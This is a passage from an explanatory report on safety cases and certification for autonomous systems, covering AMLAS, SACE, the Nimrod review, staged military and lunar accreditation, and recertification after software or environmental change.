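| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in terms that suit a model | 200 metres became an error of less than 6 pixels, or 180 metres |
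| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Satellite images of South America and Oregon |
| 4. Learning | The design and training choices were sound, and the model passes the developers' own tests | In 1,000 images, 8 missed fires and no false alarms |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data from people who did not develop it | Every urban image failed |
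| 6. Deployment | It still works inside the whole system | Simulated passes over Oregon with hardware in the loop |

AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, so it does not fully fit a docking controller trained by reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, with a delivery vehicle as the example. One difficulty is that the data and learning stages overlap, because the formula that scores the vehicle's behaviour also affects which situations the vehicle explores and therefore what data it learns from. The method has not yet been fully demonstrated on a physical robot.

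York's other method covers the whole machine. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, set out eight stages:

1. Define the operating conditions and the situations the system will meet in them.
2. Identify which decisions could be dangerous in those situations.
3. Describe how the system must behave to stay safe.
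4. Turn that description into safety requirements.
5. Justify the design.
6. Find and manage the failures that the design itself could introduce.
7. Show that the system stays safe if it leaves its approved conditions.
8. Verify the result.

The seventh stage matters most for a machine that nobody can reach. The developers must show that the system recognises the limits of its approved conditions, leaves those conditions safely and has a plan for what to do outside them. SACE gives a satellite's safe mode as an example of such a plan. The system often can't measure the limits exactly, so its designers may add a margin. If a drone may fly in winds below 15 kilometres an hour with gusts of up to 20, they might have it stop flying when the steady wind reaches 12. As with backup controllers, they also have to prevent rapid switching when the wind hovers around the limit.

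SACE does not cover assurance after the system enters service or the extra problems of several machines working together, so a team building a drone swarm would need other methods as well. It also assumes that someone else has already defined "sufficiently safe".

There is little public evidence that either method is used in defence. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies* states that companies, regulators and government use both. But of the 22 York-backed projects that Preston and colleagues reviewed, one was in space (the wildfire satellite), three were maritime and none was listed under defence. The clearest defence example is a talk by a Thales engineer, listed in UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026), about aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS and requiring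 more evidence as human control decreases.

### When the evidence disagrees

The wildfire team had conflicting evidence. Its own tests found almost no problems, but when people from another organisation chose the images, the network raised many false alarms in every urban one. The team wrote into the safety case that the network was unsuitable for urban areas, rather than averaging the results. This was right, because the two sets of tests had measured different things. The team had noted earlier that intense heat in towns might have been wrongly labelled as fire in its data, which could be the cause. The restriction would be easy to enforce with a map, but the network would then not report fires at the edges of towns, which firefighters badly need to know about.

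The team handled its false-alarm results less convincingly. In the simulated passes over Oregon, it judged unclear cases by eye and counted 0, 27 or 96 false alarms, depending on how strict it was. Hawkins and colleagues write that the strictest count "marginally missed" the limit of 52, but 96 is nearly double that. The limit also covers a whole month, in which eight satellites would pass over Oregon many times. The limit came from NASA's existing alert service, which raises about 52 false alarms a month among some 5,000 detections across the United States, or 1 percent. Even the middle count, 27 out of 921, is about 3 percent. A reviewer should ask for a new test with the counting rule fixed beforehand.

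A trial can also fail when the proof seems sound. Suppose the docking satellite hits a mock-up at 0.2 metres a second on an air-cushion table, and nobody can find a mistake in the braking proof. The engineers should look for an assumption in the proof that was false in the trial. They might find that crumpled foil makes the rangefinder read up to 2 metres too far. They could then fit a better sensor, or redo the proof to allow for a 2-metre error. The new rule would limit the speed to 0.25 metres a second at a reading of 5 metres, and to 0.05 for the last 2 metres, which would take 40 seconds. The team would then repeat the trial. Until the satellite passes, the failed trial should outweigh the proof, because the top claim is about a real satellite and one real collision would refute it.

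Suppose the satellite has docked 40 times without trouble, and researchers then show that a pattern printed on the target makes the camera network steer off course. The 40 dockings are still evidence about ordinary targets, but not about targets that someone has altered to carry such a pattern. Even for ordinary targets, by the 3/n rule, they show only that fewer than about 7.5 percent of dockings fail. The team writing the safety case could keep the claim for targets it has inspected and withdraw it for all others. If torn insulation could produce a similar pattern by accident, the claim about ordinary targets becomes weaker too.

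A reviewer cannot simply add up confidence scores for each item, because overall confidence also depends on how the doubts are related. If a reviewer is 90 percent confident in each of the three docking sub-claims and all three must be true, confidence in the top claim is 73 percent if the doubts are independent. It could be as low as 70 percent if only one sub-claim can be false at a time, or as high as 90 percent if all three doubts come from the same doubt about the rangefinder. Extra evidence for a single claim has the same problem, because two tests that rely on the same faulty simulator can both give wrong results. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) proposes sorting evidence into four categories and tracing how each contributes to the safety argument, which at least makes such shared causes easier to see.

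### The Nimrod and the case for a conclusion already reached

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have exposed that danger.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems, which wrote the safety case, left about 40 percent of the hazards open and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence when it handed over the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, still supported the sign-off.

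The main criticism of safety cases in general is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among several published objections, along with the lack of guidance on writing a good argument and the difficulty of expressing uncertainty. The safety case for an autonomous system may be especially vulnerable to this bias, because the system's developers have often spent years trying to persuade doubters that it works.

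Defenders usually reply that independent reviewers should check the argument. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, so independence is not enough. Reviewers also need time to read the evidence, rewards for finding holes and the power to refuse to sign. Another reply is to record doubts in the safety case itself. SACE marks points in the argument, such as the list of hazards, where whoever writes the case must separately justify their confidence. The docking team could record that its mock-up has newer foil than the real target, name a test that would show whether this matters, and leave the entry open until the test is run. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases".

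I think these replies justify keeping safety cases, since a team that believes its aircraft is safe can be careless with a checklist too. But an official who receives a safety case with no open doubts should be worried.

### Who accepts the risk, and in what stages

After the Nimrod review, the Ministry of Defence made named senior people, called duty holders, responsible for risks to life. They rely on one approval that equipment is "safe to operate" and another that its crew will "operate safely", much as a car needs a roadworthiness certificate and its driver needs a licence. Spayne, Lacey and colleagues argue in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* that an autonomous machine falls between the two, because the people who certify equipment don't assess judgment and the people who train crews can't assess training data.

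The proposed third approval is called "safe to operate itself safely". Its six steps are preparing the organisation, mapping the system and its surroundings, assessing risk, deciding whether to go ahead, monitoring in service, and disposal. The fourth step includes asking whether the machine needs to be autonomous. A new system would receive only interim accreditation for a particular environment. It could earn full accreditation by consistently performing safely, and the authorities could withdraw either at any time.

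Interim accreditation is a reasonable way to treat a system with a short record. But if the system is a weapon, bystanders would bear the risk while the record builds up, and a few months of good performance would be little evidence of how often it makes rare mistakes. According to Cranfield University, which hosted the research, the framework drew on 20 interviews and was still being tested in workshops before its final version.

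Maritime engineers have concentrated on the evidence that goes into the safety case. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, consider AMLAS not yet suited to the highest levels of assurance. They propose extending the industrial standard IEC 61508 with a 2024 technical report, IEC TR 5469, which grades AI by how much it decides and whether existing safety methods can cover it. Rule-based software that does not learn can usually follow IEC 61508, but a neural network that recognises ships needs additional methods. The proposal would give developers of different ships a common approach, but it would not settle what regulators accept. A mandatory international code for autonomous ships is not expected until 2032.

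For robots on the Moon, *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* proposes four phases:

| Phase | Who controls the robot |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody yet: engineers test the hardware and software on Earth |
| I | People on Earth, while the autonomy software watches and advises |
| II | The software, while people on Earth approve its plans and can stop it |
| III | The software alone, with occasional checks |

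The robot repeats the same tasks at the same site in Phases I and II, so engineers can compare the software with a human operator. To leave a phase, the robot must complete a set number of trials, starting with single actions such as gripping a load and working up to whole operations, including recovery from a missed grip. The number depends on what a failure could damage. If the stakeholders wanted 99.7 percent success, the 3/n rule would require about 1,000 successful grips in a row. At ten minutes per grip, testing this one action would take about a week of continuous work.

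The first trial is meant to use a robotic arm on a stationary lander after its main mission has ended, with no people or other companies' equipment nearby, which is a sensible place to begin. Moving from Phase II to Phase III is the hard step because human corrections can hide failures, as they can with safety pilots. Engineers should count every correction in Phase II as a failed trial.

### Approval after a change

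The lunar proposal would require a rover to be recertified when its surroundings change, but not necessarily from the beginning. For example, if a second rover arrives, the first may need new driving trials while its arm keeps its approval. The proposal would also count earlier trials as partial evidence, much as Bayesian methods carry evidence over from one version of a system to the next.

A safety case helps when software changes because it records which claims depend on which evidence. If the docking team retrains its camera network, it needs new tests of the network but can keep the braking proof. It also has to check that the monitor is still reliable enough, because the monitor may have to intervene more often with the new network. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate tests after a weapon changes, and a safety case could help show which tests are appropriate.

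The evidence can also weaken when nobody has changed anything, for example as thrusters wear out. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) suggests estimating key figures continuously during operation and updating the argument to match, an approach known as a dynamic assurance case.

Updating a craft already in space is harder because nobody can reset it by hand. It is also slow. At 2 kilobits a second, the highest uplink rate the lunar paper gives for NASA's deep-space antennas, sending a network with a million 32-bit weights would take nearly four and a half hours. Deep Space 1's managers chose not to send the correction for the Remote Agent's deadlock because a bad update can be worse than a known fault.

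NASA has nevertheless added autonomy to rovers already on Mars. Curiosity had been there for more than three years when engineers gave it AEGIS, software that chooses rocks for the rover's laser to vaporise for analysis. Because the laser could damage the rover, the engineers built checks into AEGIS to exclude dangerous directions. They also kept all the existing checks, so the earlier safety argument still held. An earlier version of AEGIS had also run on the Opportunity rover. When a fault later pointed Curiosity's camera at the sky, AEGIS found no rocks and stopped without firing the laser.

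From landing onwards, people on Earth planned the Perseverance rover's days with a tool that used the same scheduling logic as the planner engineers later activated on board. This gave the engineers evidence of how the logic performed on real Martian days while people could still correct its plans. A military team could gather similar evidence about a retrained target recogniser by running it alongside the approved version, without acting on its output, and comparing the two sets of outputs. The comparison would not show how an enemy might respond to the new recogniser.

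A craft out of contact may have to decide whether its approval still applies. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose giving it a description of its own parts and another of the limits within which a regulator certified it, and having it check one against the other during operation. The craft does not issue itself a new certificate. If it is about to leave the limits, it has to act to keep the problem from getting worse.

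In one example, a drone must report its status to its operator every second. When its antenna is damaged, the monitor warns that the drone can no longer do so. The drone then checks whether it has lost the ability to send, to receive or both. If it can still send, it may continue. If not, it looks for another way to communicate, and as a last resort makes an emergency landing.

The docking satellite could check some of its assumptions in the same way, for instance by firing its thrusters briefly before the final approach to measure how hard they brake. But engineers would first have to turn the safety case into rules by hand, and Fisher and colleagues expect that extracting rules automatically from such long, informal documents would be extremely complex. The rules can also miss something important. Their drone passes its check if it can send messages but not receive them, which may be acceptable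 for an inspection flight. An armed drone like this could report its position every second, but its operator could not call it back.
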